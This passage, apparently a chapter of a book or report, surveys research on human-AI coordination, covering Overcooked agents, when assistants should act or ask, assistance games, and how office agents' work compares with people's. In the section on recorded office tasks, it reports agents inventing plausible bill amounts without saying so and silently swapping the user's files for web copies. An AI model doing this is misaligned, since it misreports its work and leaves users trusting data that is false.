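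In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues used the game to test *self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Self-play had produced excellent players of competitive games such as Go. An opponent's unexpected mistake in such a game only helps the agent, but a partner's mistake in a shared task hurts them both. In one of the paper's examples, an agent aims for a reward of 8 because it expects its partner to make the best choice, but the partner chooses differently and they get 1.

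The study compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a small group of other agents, and agents trained with a simple model of human play. The model had learned to imitate people from about 16 recorded games in each kitchen. Each of the 60 people recruited online then played in all five kitchens with one type of agent.

Teams with the agent trained on human play scored significantly higher overall than teams with either of the other agents. They scored highest in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other agents' teams in the remaining two. In some kitchens, they also outscored pairs of people. The result is not especially robust. The researchers had excluded 41 games that were broken or in which the person wasn't trying to cooperate, and with those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance.

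The self-play agents' habits explain some of their trouble. In a ring-shaped kitchen, such an agent usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the task. If a person came the other way, it kept bumping into them until they gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for soup from it while its partner filled the other. The agent trained on human play used both pots and could either lead or follow.

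The differences were smaller with real people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because people adapt. In a cramped kitchen, the self-play agents kept taking one route to the delivery point even if someone was standing in it, and people learned to stay clear. A team's score counts the soups, so it doesn't measure which partner adapted. Similarly, a sales report can be finished on time because the analyst has learned to work around the AI.

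### New partners in new kitchens

An agent that works with the public has to cooperate with people it has never met, which researchers call *zero-shot coordination*. Practicing with simulated partners that imitate a few recorded players may not prepare it for this. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared such imitations with real players of a cooking game and found that the imitations didn't cover all the ways people divided the cooking and the deliveries. An agent can therefore do well with simulated people and still fail with some real ones.

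One remedy is to train the agent with partners that follow different conventions. A convention is a habit that works well as long as both partners keep to it, such as always circling the kitchen clockwise. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that in a study with people in the ring-shaped kitchen, only the agent trained this way beat the average score with an expert human partner. The result barely reached statistical significance.

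Another way is to train the agent with partners that play imperfectly in varied ways. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested this with 40 people in one-minute games. They scored higher with the new agent than with earlier types, and had fewer collisions with it per soup delivered.

These methods prepare an agent for new people but not necessarily for new kitchens. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, because it would need more general habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) that later research supported this idea, but they found that variety of kitchens wasn't always enough. In a simple task where two agents had to meet at the same goal, self-play agents trained with many goal locations coped well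 with new locations. When the partner was new too, they did only about half as well as the agent Zhang and colleagues developed.

That agent trains in many computer-generated kitchens with varied partners, including copies saved early, midway and late in their own training, so some are clumsy and others skilled. The agent also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later, which it can't do well without predicting its partner's next move.

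Seventy-three people then played a short game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens that the new agent had not trained in. Four of the five other agents had trained in those kitchens, but teams with the new agent still scored significantly higher than teams with any other agent. People also rated the new agent as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

In tests with AI partners, the agent adapted to its partner's skill. In one situation, the agent is holding an onion next to a pot that has only one onion in it, while another pot already has two. It tends to use the nearer pot if its partner is skilled, which is quicker as long as the partner adds the last onion. With an unskilled partner, it is more likely to go to the fuller pot and complete a soup itself. The analyst needs something very close to this from an AI that might leave her with either one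 finished table or two half-finished ones. But the agent's estimates of its human partners' skill only loosely matched the experience they reported, so it may often misjudge how skilled a partner is.

### What the games leave out

In chess, the goal never changes, but the analyst may see the clean table and decide that her presentation should be about refunds instead of growth. If the AI has simplified the table to make the growth charts easy, it may have removed the columns she now needs. Leela can also estimate the probability of winning from any chess position, while no engine can estimate how likely a half-finished spreadsheet is to become a good report. A developer could measure something similar by interrupting the AI at random points, giving the unfinished table to another analyst, and recording how long that analyst takes to finish it and how many mistakes she makes.

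The partners in these games also can't talk to each other. Tandem-trained models write a solution in a shared text, but they never use it to ask each other what a step means. In an office, a note saying that negative amounts in column H are refunds can make a difficult table easy to continue. The chess agents gave up strength so that weaker partners could continue their games, but an AI that can leave such notes may not have to give up as much efficiency.

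Partners in an office also learn, but neither Maia 1100 nor Carroll and colleagues' model of human play adapts with experience. Hamade and colleagues tested what happens when the weak players are stronger than the agent was designed for. When Maia 1900 replaced Maia 1100 on both teams, the tree agent's share in the coin-toss game dropped from 56.5 to 41.5 per cent. Agents designed for Maia 1900 still beat Leela when the weak players were Maia 1100. The researchers suspect that the agents designed for weaker players lost because they set traps that stronger opponents avoided. An AI that only helps wouldn't have that problem, so these results may not mean that an AI should slightly overestimate its partner when it is unsure.

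People can learn a good deal even within one game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) had people play Overcooked for four minutes, several times longer than in many earlier studies, partly to see how well agents adapted during play. The analyst works with her AI for months, so she has more time to learn. By the following autumn she may be able to extend the nested formula herself, and then the sheet with one column per step, which she once needed, will only give her more to scroll through.

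## When should the AI stop and hand the task back?

In the coin-toss chess game, chance determined when the weaker partner took over, but an AI at work can usually choose when to hand the task back. If it stops too early, the analyst has to do work the AI could have done for her. If it stops too late, it makes a decision that was hers to make, and she has to notice that decision before she can undo it.

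### Act, ask or do nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz treated the decision as a choice made under uncertainty about what the person wants. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. His test system at Microsoft, LookOut, scanned each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

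The best option is the one with the highest expected utility, which is its average value weighted by probability. If $p$ is the probability that the user has the goal $G$, the expected utility of acting is

$$eu(A)=p\,u(A,G)+(1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

Here $u(A,G)$ is the value of acting when the user has the goal, and $u(A,\neg G)$ is the value of acting when the user doesn't. The same formula applies to asking and to doing nothing, each with its own values.

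In an example with invented figures, the Oslo office reports its sales in kroner, and the AI has to judge whether the analyst wants them in pounds. If it converts them against her wishes, she loses 20 minutes restoring the old amounts. If it leaves them and she wanted pounds, she loses 10 minutes converting them herself. If $p$ is the probability that she wants pounds, she loses an average of $20(1-p)$ minutes when the AI converts and $10p$ minutes when it does nothing. Asking takes two minutes of her time, whatever the answer.

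Asking is better than doing nothing when $10p$ is more than 2, that is, when $p$ is above 0.2. Converting is better than asking when $20(1-p)$ is less than 2, that is, when $p$ is above 0.9. The AI should therefore ask when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.9. If it had no way to ask, it should convert only when $p$ is above two thirds, the point where $20(1-p)$ equals $10p$.

| Situation | Ask if $p$ is above | Act without asking if $p$ is above |
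|---|---|---|
| A question costs 2 minutes | 20% | 90% |
| A question costs 5 minutes, because she is busy | 50% | 75% |
| A question costs 2 minutes, but undoing a mistake takes 200 | 20% | 99% |

With the original figures of 20 and 10 minutes, the AI should never ask if a question would take more than 6 minutes and 40 seconds of the user's time. The user's attention also affects the other losses. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold is lower for someone in a hurry, who loses more if the software does nothing.

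He also recommended that software do less when it is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the most likely week and left the rest to the user. In the sales table, the AI could put the converted amounts in a new column at the far right, which the analyst can delete in one minute. Acting then always takes less of the analyst's expected time than asking, and it is better than doing nothing whenever $p$ is above one in eleven.

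### Stopping at a decision point

LookOut had only one goal to consider, and Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 emails. But an AI that writes text or code can make a wrong assumption at almost any word. Programmers often accept a long suggestion from an AI and then spend time fixing the one part that was based on a wrong assumption. The AI should have stopped at the *decision point*, where the next step depended on what the programmer wanted and nobody could predict that step from the code so far.

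*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes Empower, a method for training assistants to stop where the person's next choice would shape the result. *Empowerment* is the influence that a person's next actions have on later states, such as the finished program. The method measures this by how much an observer would learn about the later text from seeing the person's next action. If the only sensible action is to close a bracket, the observer learns nothing. If the person is equally likely to choose any of four options, and each leads to a different program, the observer learns two bits. The assistant should therefore write the parts where the person has little influence and leave the choices that shape the program to the person.

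Let $x$ be the text so far, $a$ the next thing the person writes, and $f$ the later text. Empowerment is then the mutual information between $a$ and $f$:

$$I(a;f\mid x)=H(a\mid x)-H(a\mid f,x)\ \le\ H(a\mid x)$$

The entropy $H(a\mid x)$ measures how uncertain the next action is. It is never smaller than the empowerment, and it is much easier to estimate because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Ellis and colleagues therefore use predictability as a stand-in for low empowerment.

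To make a training example, they take a finished text and cut it at a random point. A language model then estimates how probable each of the following tokens was, given the text before it. If these probabilities are $p_1, p_2,\dots$ and the threshold is $\tau$, the method keeps the longest continuation whose cumulative probability is above the threshold:

$$i^*=\max\{\,i:\ p_1p_2\cdots p_i>\tau\,\}$$

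Suppose the text contains the sentence "Sales in the third quarter of 2026 rose", and the cut comes after "third". The model gives "quarter" a probability of 0.95, "of" 0.90, "2026" 0.97 and "rose" 0.40. The cumulative probability is about 0.86 after two words, 0.83 after three and 0.33 after four. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write "quarter of 2026" and stop, so that the analyst decides what to say about the sales.

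The method doesn't require ratings from people or a guess about their goals. The threshold is used only during training, and afterwards the assistant stops where it has learned to stop.

In their simulations, Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.80, which would end the suggestion at the same word. After a pilot with people, they chose about 0.06 for the main user study. At that setting the assistant would have learned to write "rose" as well, so the version people tried would make some fairly open choices for them.

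### Trials with people and simulated programmers

Eighteen people took part in the double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for up to 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained with Empower, while the other lacked that training and had its suggestions limited to 20 tokens.

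| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Most people (78 per cent) said they would enjoy using Empower more. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted a 31 per cent larger share of them, though the difference was less than two percentage points. People also tended to find its suggestions more relevant, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

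These averages imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained assistant. Empower's advantage was that people had about 120 fewer unwanted suggestions to read and turn down. The study measured preferences and keystrokes, so it doesn't show whether anyone solved more of the problem. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from stopping at good points and how much from interrupting less.

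The simulations separate these better. A larger language model played the programmer, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then writing up to 10 tokens itself. Some of the baseline assistants had trained on the same programs but had learned to continue for 10 tokens, 20 tokens or a random length. With Gemma-3-27B as the programmer, the pairs with an Empower assistant solved 17 to 18 per cent of 554 competition problems, while the best baselines solved 7 to 10 per cent, depending on the model behind the assistant. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, Empower also did best, but for one of the three assistant models it solved 21.8 per cent against 19.8 per cent for the best baseline, a gap about the size of the standard error.

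With Llama as the programmer, an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens had a higher acceptance rate than Empower in all three comparisons, but Llama solved fewer problems with it than with Empower. Short suggestions are easy to accept but can still be wrong. Ellis and colleagues therefore also used a score that gives less credit for a correct program the more the programmer had to read and write, counting reading as a fifth of the effort of writing. Empower also had the highest score on this measure.

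The simulations probably overstate how well the method works. The training programs came from the same language model that later played the programmer, so the assistant had practised predicting the partner it was tested with. No baseline had the programmer working alone, so the results don't show how much any of the assistants helped. Ellis and colleagues also note that they tested only competition problems, which can look very different from everyday code.

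### Predictable is not the same as safe

A word that is hard to predict may not matter to anyone. The AI can't tell whether the analyst will name a new column "Total", "Sum" or "Amount", but she would be happy with any of them. Empower would make the AI stop there because it estimates only the entropy of her next action. Calculating empowerment exactly wouldn't solve this, because the name will appear in every later formula and so greatly influence the later text, even though the choice is unimportant.

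Long stretches of ordinary text can also trigger a stop. If every word has a probability of 0.95, the cumulative probability is 0.51 after 13 words and 0.49 after 14. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant stops after the thirteenth word even if there is no decision to make.

The opposite mistake, where the model is sure of a wrong step, is more dangerous. A model could be 97 per cent sure that the next step is to delete the rows with negative amounts, even though those rows are the analyst's refunds. The model is most confident when it follows common practice, so it can be confidently wrong about a person who works differently. The training examples don't reveal this problem, because each one continues with what the writer actually wrote.

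Empower's threshold doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake would do. This matters little in a code editor, where nothing happens until the programmer accepts the suggestion. An agent that deletes rows or sends emails needs a higher threshold for those actions than for naming a column, as in Horvitz's calculation. It must also stay within its authorised scope, however confident its predictions are.

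Both methods depend on accurate probabilities. If an AI is right only 70 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent, it will convert the kroner when it should have asked. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a small model that uses such signals of uncertainty to decide when to pass a task to a stronger one. In simulations, this method failed when the probabilities were poorly calibrated. The paper leaves open whether current language models' probabilities are accurate enough.

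### Working out what the person wants

Inferring the person's goal, which Empower does not attempt, is a large part of the assistant's job in an *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a range of preferences the human might have and narrows it by watching what the human does.

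In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if $\theta$ is below a third, one of each if it is between a third and two thirds, and two paperclips otherwise. A robot that sees two staples can conclude that $\theta$ is between 0 and a third, with an average of a sixth. Ninety staples are then worth 75 on average, while 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

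A human who knows that the robot is learning should sometimes act differently than she would alone. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she gets 1.02 from making two staples and 1.00 from making one of each. But if the robot sees her make two staples, it makes 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If it sees her make one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own work but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. Similarly, the analyst might correct one refund and one duplicate by hand, because the AI can learn more from them than from the five easiest rows.

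In an assistance game, the assistant waits when watching the person's next action is worth more than acting on its current guess about the person's goal, so it needs no separate rule for stopping. Calculating which is worth more is very hard when there are many possible goals, and early studies used only about ten.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to building houses in the video game Minecraft, where the task had more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. The person can see a plan of the house but the assistant can't. A standard training method produced an assistant that built almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. The AssistanceZero method instead learns to predict the house and the person's actions, then searches ahead for the assistant's most useful action.

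The researchers compared AssistanceZero with an assistant modelled on code completion, which, much like one trained with Empower, acted only when it was confident about the person's next action. A simulated person needed an average of 245 actions to build a house alone, 240 with the code-completion assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. Predicting the next block saves the person one block at a time, but an assistant that has inferred the shape of the roof can finish it while the person builds something else.

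Sixteen people then built houses under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

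Minecraft suits this approach because the goal stays fixed, as in chess, and a wrong block takes one action to remove. But if the AI wrongly infers from two corrections that the analyst wants every similar customer name merged, she may need an hour to undo the merges.

The mathematics also remains difficult. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) says that planning is still too slow to do while the assistant is working, and offers an exact solution only for problems where a single step can settle the assistant's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives fast methods for repeated games that are guaranteed to approach about 63 per cent of the best possible result. It also proves that no fast method can guarantee more if a widely held assumption about computation is true.

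### Asking, and what it costs

If the analyst never touches a negative amount, the AI can't learn what one means by watching her. It can ask her, but first it has to realise that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that language models had trouble telling complete instructions for software tasks from incomplete ones. When the models did interact with the user about incomplete instructions, their performance improved by up to 74 per cent.

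*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading models of early 2026 on 300 software and database tasks. People had removed or blurred three to five necessary facts in each task. In one, for example, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" but wasn't told how quick a stop had to be. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about the missing facts. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

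| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, all facts given | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The test is strict, because an agent that asks about four of five missing facts still fails the task. But the models often didn't ask at all. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex uncovered 14 per cent of the missing facts and Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61 per cent. Only about half of each model's questions were relevant. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, rewarding it for relevant questions and for uncovering more of the missing facts. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including kinds it hadn't trained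 on.

Asking everything at the start wouldn't have worked, because an AI can't ask which version of the northern office's file to use until it has found that there are two. Similarly, when Claude Opus 4.6 could see only the description of a database task, it uncovered 11 per cent of the missing facts, compared with 61 per cent when it could also look at the database.

In everyday use, Anthropic's coding agent pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to a 2026 study by the company reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This comparison doesn't show whether the agent asks the right questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, because they add irrelevant information to the agent's instructions.

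How much a question delays work depends on what else the AI and the person could be doing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that rely on one busy person for answers. In their example, an agent building a daily sales report asks which time zone defines a business day, while another agent asks the same person whether customers can combine two discounts. Instead of asking, each agent could search for its answer or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

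Searching becomes less promising with each failure. If the records contain the answer with probability $p$, and a search finds an answer that is there with probability $\alpha$, then after $k$ failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k)=\frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With $p$ at 0.6 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. The chance falls to 21 per cent after one failure and 8 per cent after three, so at some point it is better to ask than to search again.

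Wang and colleagues show that an agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking its question sooner. Suppose the AI has 30 minutes of cleaning left that doesn't depend on the refund rule, and the analyst usually takes 20 minutes to reply. If the AI asks now, the answer arrives while it is still cleaning, but if it waits until the cleaning is done, the table is 20 minutes late.

When several agents have questions for one person, the best one to answer next depends on all the questions waiting. In simulations, Wang and colleagues' method for coordinating agents reduced total costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three standard rules for when to ask. But they assumed the costs of interrupting and answering rather than measuring them. HiL-Bench and *Asking What Matters* used simulated users, who lose no time or concentration when an agent interrupts them. Horvitz did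 time several real users, and found that they spent longer on long emails before they were ready for help with scheduling. LookOut therefore waited longer to offer help when an email was long.

An AI can also keep searching after it has asked a question. If it finds the refund rule in the finance department's template before the analyst gets to its question, it can withdraw the question, and she loses only the moment she spent noticing the message.

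## Do today's agents do their part the way people would?

The analyst can give her sales table to a general-purpose agent today, without waiting for someone to build these methods into a product. The agent uses a language model to open files, run commands and click through websites until the task is done. Researchers can record people and agents doing the same jobs to find out whether agents work the way people do.

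### Recording people and agents at work

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) made such recordings for 16 office tasks. The tasks required skills in data analysis, engineering, computation (which includes administrative work), writing and design. They included checking several days of attendance records, matching invoices, writing a job description and designing a company's landing page. The researchers estimate that these five skills are involved in 71.9 per cent of the tasks in 287 US occupations that use computers.

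Three freelancers with relevant experience worked on each of the 16 tasks, which produced 48 recordings. They could use any software, including AI. Four agents each attempted all 16 tasks, which produced another 64 recordings. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

A raw recording is a list of clicks and keystrokes with screenshots, and the average person's list had 5,831 entries. To make the recordings comparable, Wang and colleagues turned each one into a *workflow*, a sequence of steps that each serve a recognisable goal. A program first splits the recording wherever the screen changes sharply, such as when someone switches from a browser to a spreadsheet. A language model then joins neighbouring pieces that belong together and describes the goal of each step. For example, widening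 a column, making the header bold and adding borders become a single formatting step. Large steps can contain smaller ones, down to single clicks.

To compare two workflows, a language model pairs the steps that do the same thing, and the researchers correct the pairs by hand. They then calculate the share of all steps in both workflows that were paired, and the share of paired steps that come in the same order.

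Suppose the analyst collects the regional files, combines them, corrects the dates, removes duplicates and checks the totals. An AI does the first four steps in the same order but then writes a summary instead of checking the totals. Eight of their ten combined steps match a step the other took, so the match is 80 per cent, and the order is fully preserved. If the AI removes duplicates before it corrects the dates, the match is still 80 per cent but the order score falls. The AI may also miss duplicates whose dates are in different formats.

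### The same steps, done in code

By these measures, agents work much like people. They shared 83.0 per cent of their steps with people, and 99.8 per cent of those shared steps were in the same order. The 83.0 per cent is an average of the scores for the five skills. Across all pairs of a person and an agent, the match was lower, at 74.6 per cent. When agents reached the end of a task, 84.4 per cent of their steps matched those of people who worked without AI, about the same as the match among those people (84.0 per cent).

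The table shows the match for each skill beside the success rates. The success rate is the share of a task's checkpoints that the worker passed, according to an automatic test.

| Skill | Steps matched between people and agents | People's success | Agents' average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 90.0% | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Computation | 88.0% | 71.5% | 49.3% |
| Data analysis | 84.5% | 82.3% | 52.1% |
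| Writing | 80.3% | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| Design | 72.1% | 91.7% | 60.6% |

Agents followed people's steps most closely in engineering, where they succeeded least often. Each skill has only two to four tasks, too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that an agent can follow the expected steps and still do them badly.

The step descriptions can also make an agent's work look more like a person's than it is. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions often repeated the user's instruction, even when the agent had done something else. In their example, the agent made up entries for five receipts, but the step was described as writing a script to extract the data. A step like that could count as matching the work of a person who read the receipts.

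The similarity mostly disappears in how agents carry out each step. People used a variety of programs with windows and menus, such as Excel and PowerPoint, while agents wrote code, even to make slides and logos. The paper reports that agents used code 93.8 per cent of the time, which would be 60 of the 64 recordings. The exceptions it describes were OpenHands agents that got stuck trying to find the files and never reached the main part of the task.

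Wang and colleagues compared the smaller steps inside each matched step. Agents shared 34.9 per cent of these with people who also used code, but only 7.1 per cent with people who didn't. One agent, OpenHands with GPT-4o, raised the first figure because it shared 60 per cent with people who used code. The other three averaged about 27 per cent with people who used code and 6 per cent with people who didn't.

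The agents also differed from each other in how they made the landing page. One drew a picture with a Python library, one wrote a web page in HTML, one used an image generator and one used a tool its developer had built for such jobs. A client who expected a web page might therefore get a picture instead.

An analyst who works in Excel would recognise about one in fourteen of an agent's smaller steps. This may not matter if she hands over the whole cleaning step and gets her own spreadsheet back with the changes marked. It matters much more if she wants to take over halfway through, because she would find a half-written script where she expected a half-cleaned sheet. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about tools. If a person and an agent trade whole steps, only the one doing the step needs to be able to use the tool, but if they share a step, the tool has to work for both. *CrabOS*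 (Yang and Ma, 2026) proposes an operating system that keeps all work as readable text, so neither party has to convert it at each handoff.

### Invented figures and substituted files

People passed an average of 84.6 per cent of the checkpoints. The agents passed between 34.5 per cent (OpenHands with GPT-4o) and 53.0 per cent (Manus). A few results came closer to people's. For example, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91.7 per cent on the two writing tasks.

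Some failures would be hard for a partner to notice. In one task, workers had to copy amounts from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet, which people find easy. An agent that couldn't read the pictures made up plausible amounts and handed over a normal-looking spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. In another task, the user supplied companies' annual reports as PDFs, but the agent had trouble extracting the numbers, so it used reports it found on the web instead. Those reports are public, so the switch may have done no harm. But if an agent couldn't open the northern office's file and used an older copy from the shared drive, the analyst would see nothing wrong with the table.

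In data analysis, the most serious problem was wrong calculations, which affected 37.5 per cent of cases (six of the 16 recordings, if each counts as a case). Wang and colleagues think these errors probably came from false assumptions about the instructions, such as grouping entries by date when nobody had asked for it. Code based on such an assumption may run without errors but answer a different question from the one asked.

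File formats caused other failures. Agents tend to write in formats that suit programs, such as Markdown and HTML, while people want Word documents and PowerPoint slides. Tasks often failed because an agent couldn't get the conversion software to work.

People also did useful things that the instructions didn't mention. They chose fonts and colours with care, and two of the three who designed the landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops. The agents' pages were all for laptops only. Most clients require a landing page to work on phones, even if they don't say so, and the freelancers probably knew this from earlier jobs. Other unrequested extras can overstep the task, such as a sales forecast added to a cleaned table.

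Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage agents to invent data if it rewards them for producing an output but checks neither the steps nor the quality of the result. Their explanation is close to Ought's argument for supervising process, but the study didn't test it.

### Speed and the cost of checking

On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3 per cent less time than people. At that rate, an agent would finish the analyst's two-hour cleaning job in 14 minutes. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, savings of 96.2 and 90.4 per cent respectively.

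These figures don't include the time a person spends checking the work. Agents also took 96.4 per cent fewer actions than people on these tasks, but the number of actions is a poor measure of effort, because an agent can write a whole file in one action and a person can't.

The freelancers' own use of AI suggests that having to check its work can slow people down. Those who used AI for single steps, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas, worked 24.3 per cent faster than those who didn't use AI. Those who had AI do the whole task worked 17.7 per cent slower, partly because of the time they spent reviewing and correcting the result. Their way of working also changed more. 40.3 per cent of their steps matched those of people who worked without AI, compared with 76.8 per cent for those who used AI for single steps.

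The slowdown would be important if it held up, but it is based on very few people. About a quarter of the 48 human recordings, or roughly 12, involved AI, and three quarters of those used it for single steps. The 24.3 per cent figure therefore comes from about nine recordings and the 17.7 per cent figure from only about three, so one slow freelancer could account for much of the difference. The freelancers also chose how to use AI. Wang and colleagues point out that people with less expertise may be more inclined to hand over everything, and those people might have been slow anyway. Trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI can separate these explanations.

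### Dividing a job by what a program can do

Wang and colleagues base their rule for dividing work on the agents' strengths. They recommend giving agents the steps that are readily programmable, meaning that a fixed program can do them reliably, as when a Python script cleans a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows.

Half-programmable steps can't be done directly in code with the tools people use. For example, a person designs a web page by moving things around in a program such as Figma, while an agent has to write HTML that produces a similar-looking page. Wang and colleagues leave open whether developers should give agents better programming tools for such work or teach them to work more like people.

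The steps that are hardest to program depend on seeing. One freelancer tried to write a program to read pictures of bills, but got poor results from text-recognition software and gave up. Looking at each bill and typing in the amount is often easier. The paper suggests leaving such steps to people for now, but predicts that these steps will become rarer.

The rule is useful because it distinguishes programmable work from boring work. Copying amounts from bills is repetitive work that many people would gladly give away, but the agents did it badly. The rule is incomplete for the sales table, though. The paper's example of a readily programmable step is cleaning a spreadsheet, and a script can delete duplicates from 4,000 rows in a moment, but someone first has to decide what counts as a duplicate. The agents' wrong calculations were failures in this kind of decision, in a field where the code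 is easy to write.

The rule also applies to each step separately. But the theory of chained steps suggests that giving the AI a step it does less well can be worthwhile if this avoids a check partway through.

To show how a person and an agent might divide work, the researchers returned to data analysis tasks that Manus had failed because it got stuck finding its way through the folders. This time a person found the files first, and Manus then did the analysis correctly. Together they were 68.7 per cent faster than the person working alone. But the researchers knew from the first attempt where the agent would get stuck, which an analyst with a new task wouldn't know. The demonstration shows that a well-chosen handoff can help an agent complete a task it had failed, but we can't infer from it how much time people would usually save.

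### Would the project accept the code?

Software developers have a regular procedure for judging whether someone else's work fits. A contributor to an open-source project proposes a change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers either merge it into the code or ask for improvements. The maintainers have to maintain whatever they merge, so they look at more than whether it works.

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. The changes were attempts to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real problems from open-source projects and scores solutions with automated tests. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers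 would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests.

That estimate already allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR mixed in 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written what. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model whose changes were accepted 34 per cent of the time would score 50 per cent. The adjusted acceptance rates were still an average of 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. Without the adjustment, maintainers would have merged only a third to a half as many changes as passed the tests.

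The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. The tests had missed both kinds of error. Other changes were rejected for poor code quality, such as code that was too long or didn't follow the project's standards. Only these last rejections were about form. According to The Decoder, many of the rejections came from functional errors, so agents writing correct code in an unexpected form explains only part of the gap.

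The reasons for rejecting changes differed between models. Claude 4 Opus got few more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected changes now fell short on quality instead of failing tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models. An agent can therefore become better at solving problems before it becomes better at doing the work the way people expect.

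METR's most important caveat is that each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the change. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The chance to revise matters a lot in shared work, where the analyst might send a table back with the comment "keep my column names" and get a good one a minute later.

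Other conditions were unusual too. The maintainers couldn't run their normal automated checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made it easier for the agents' changes to pass. The problems were small, and the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on its problems or solutions. That could raise their test scores, but it gives maintainers no obvious reason to reject the code.

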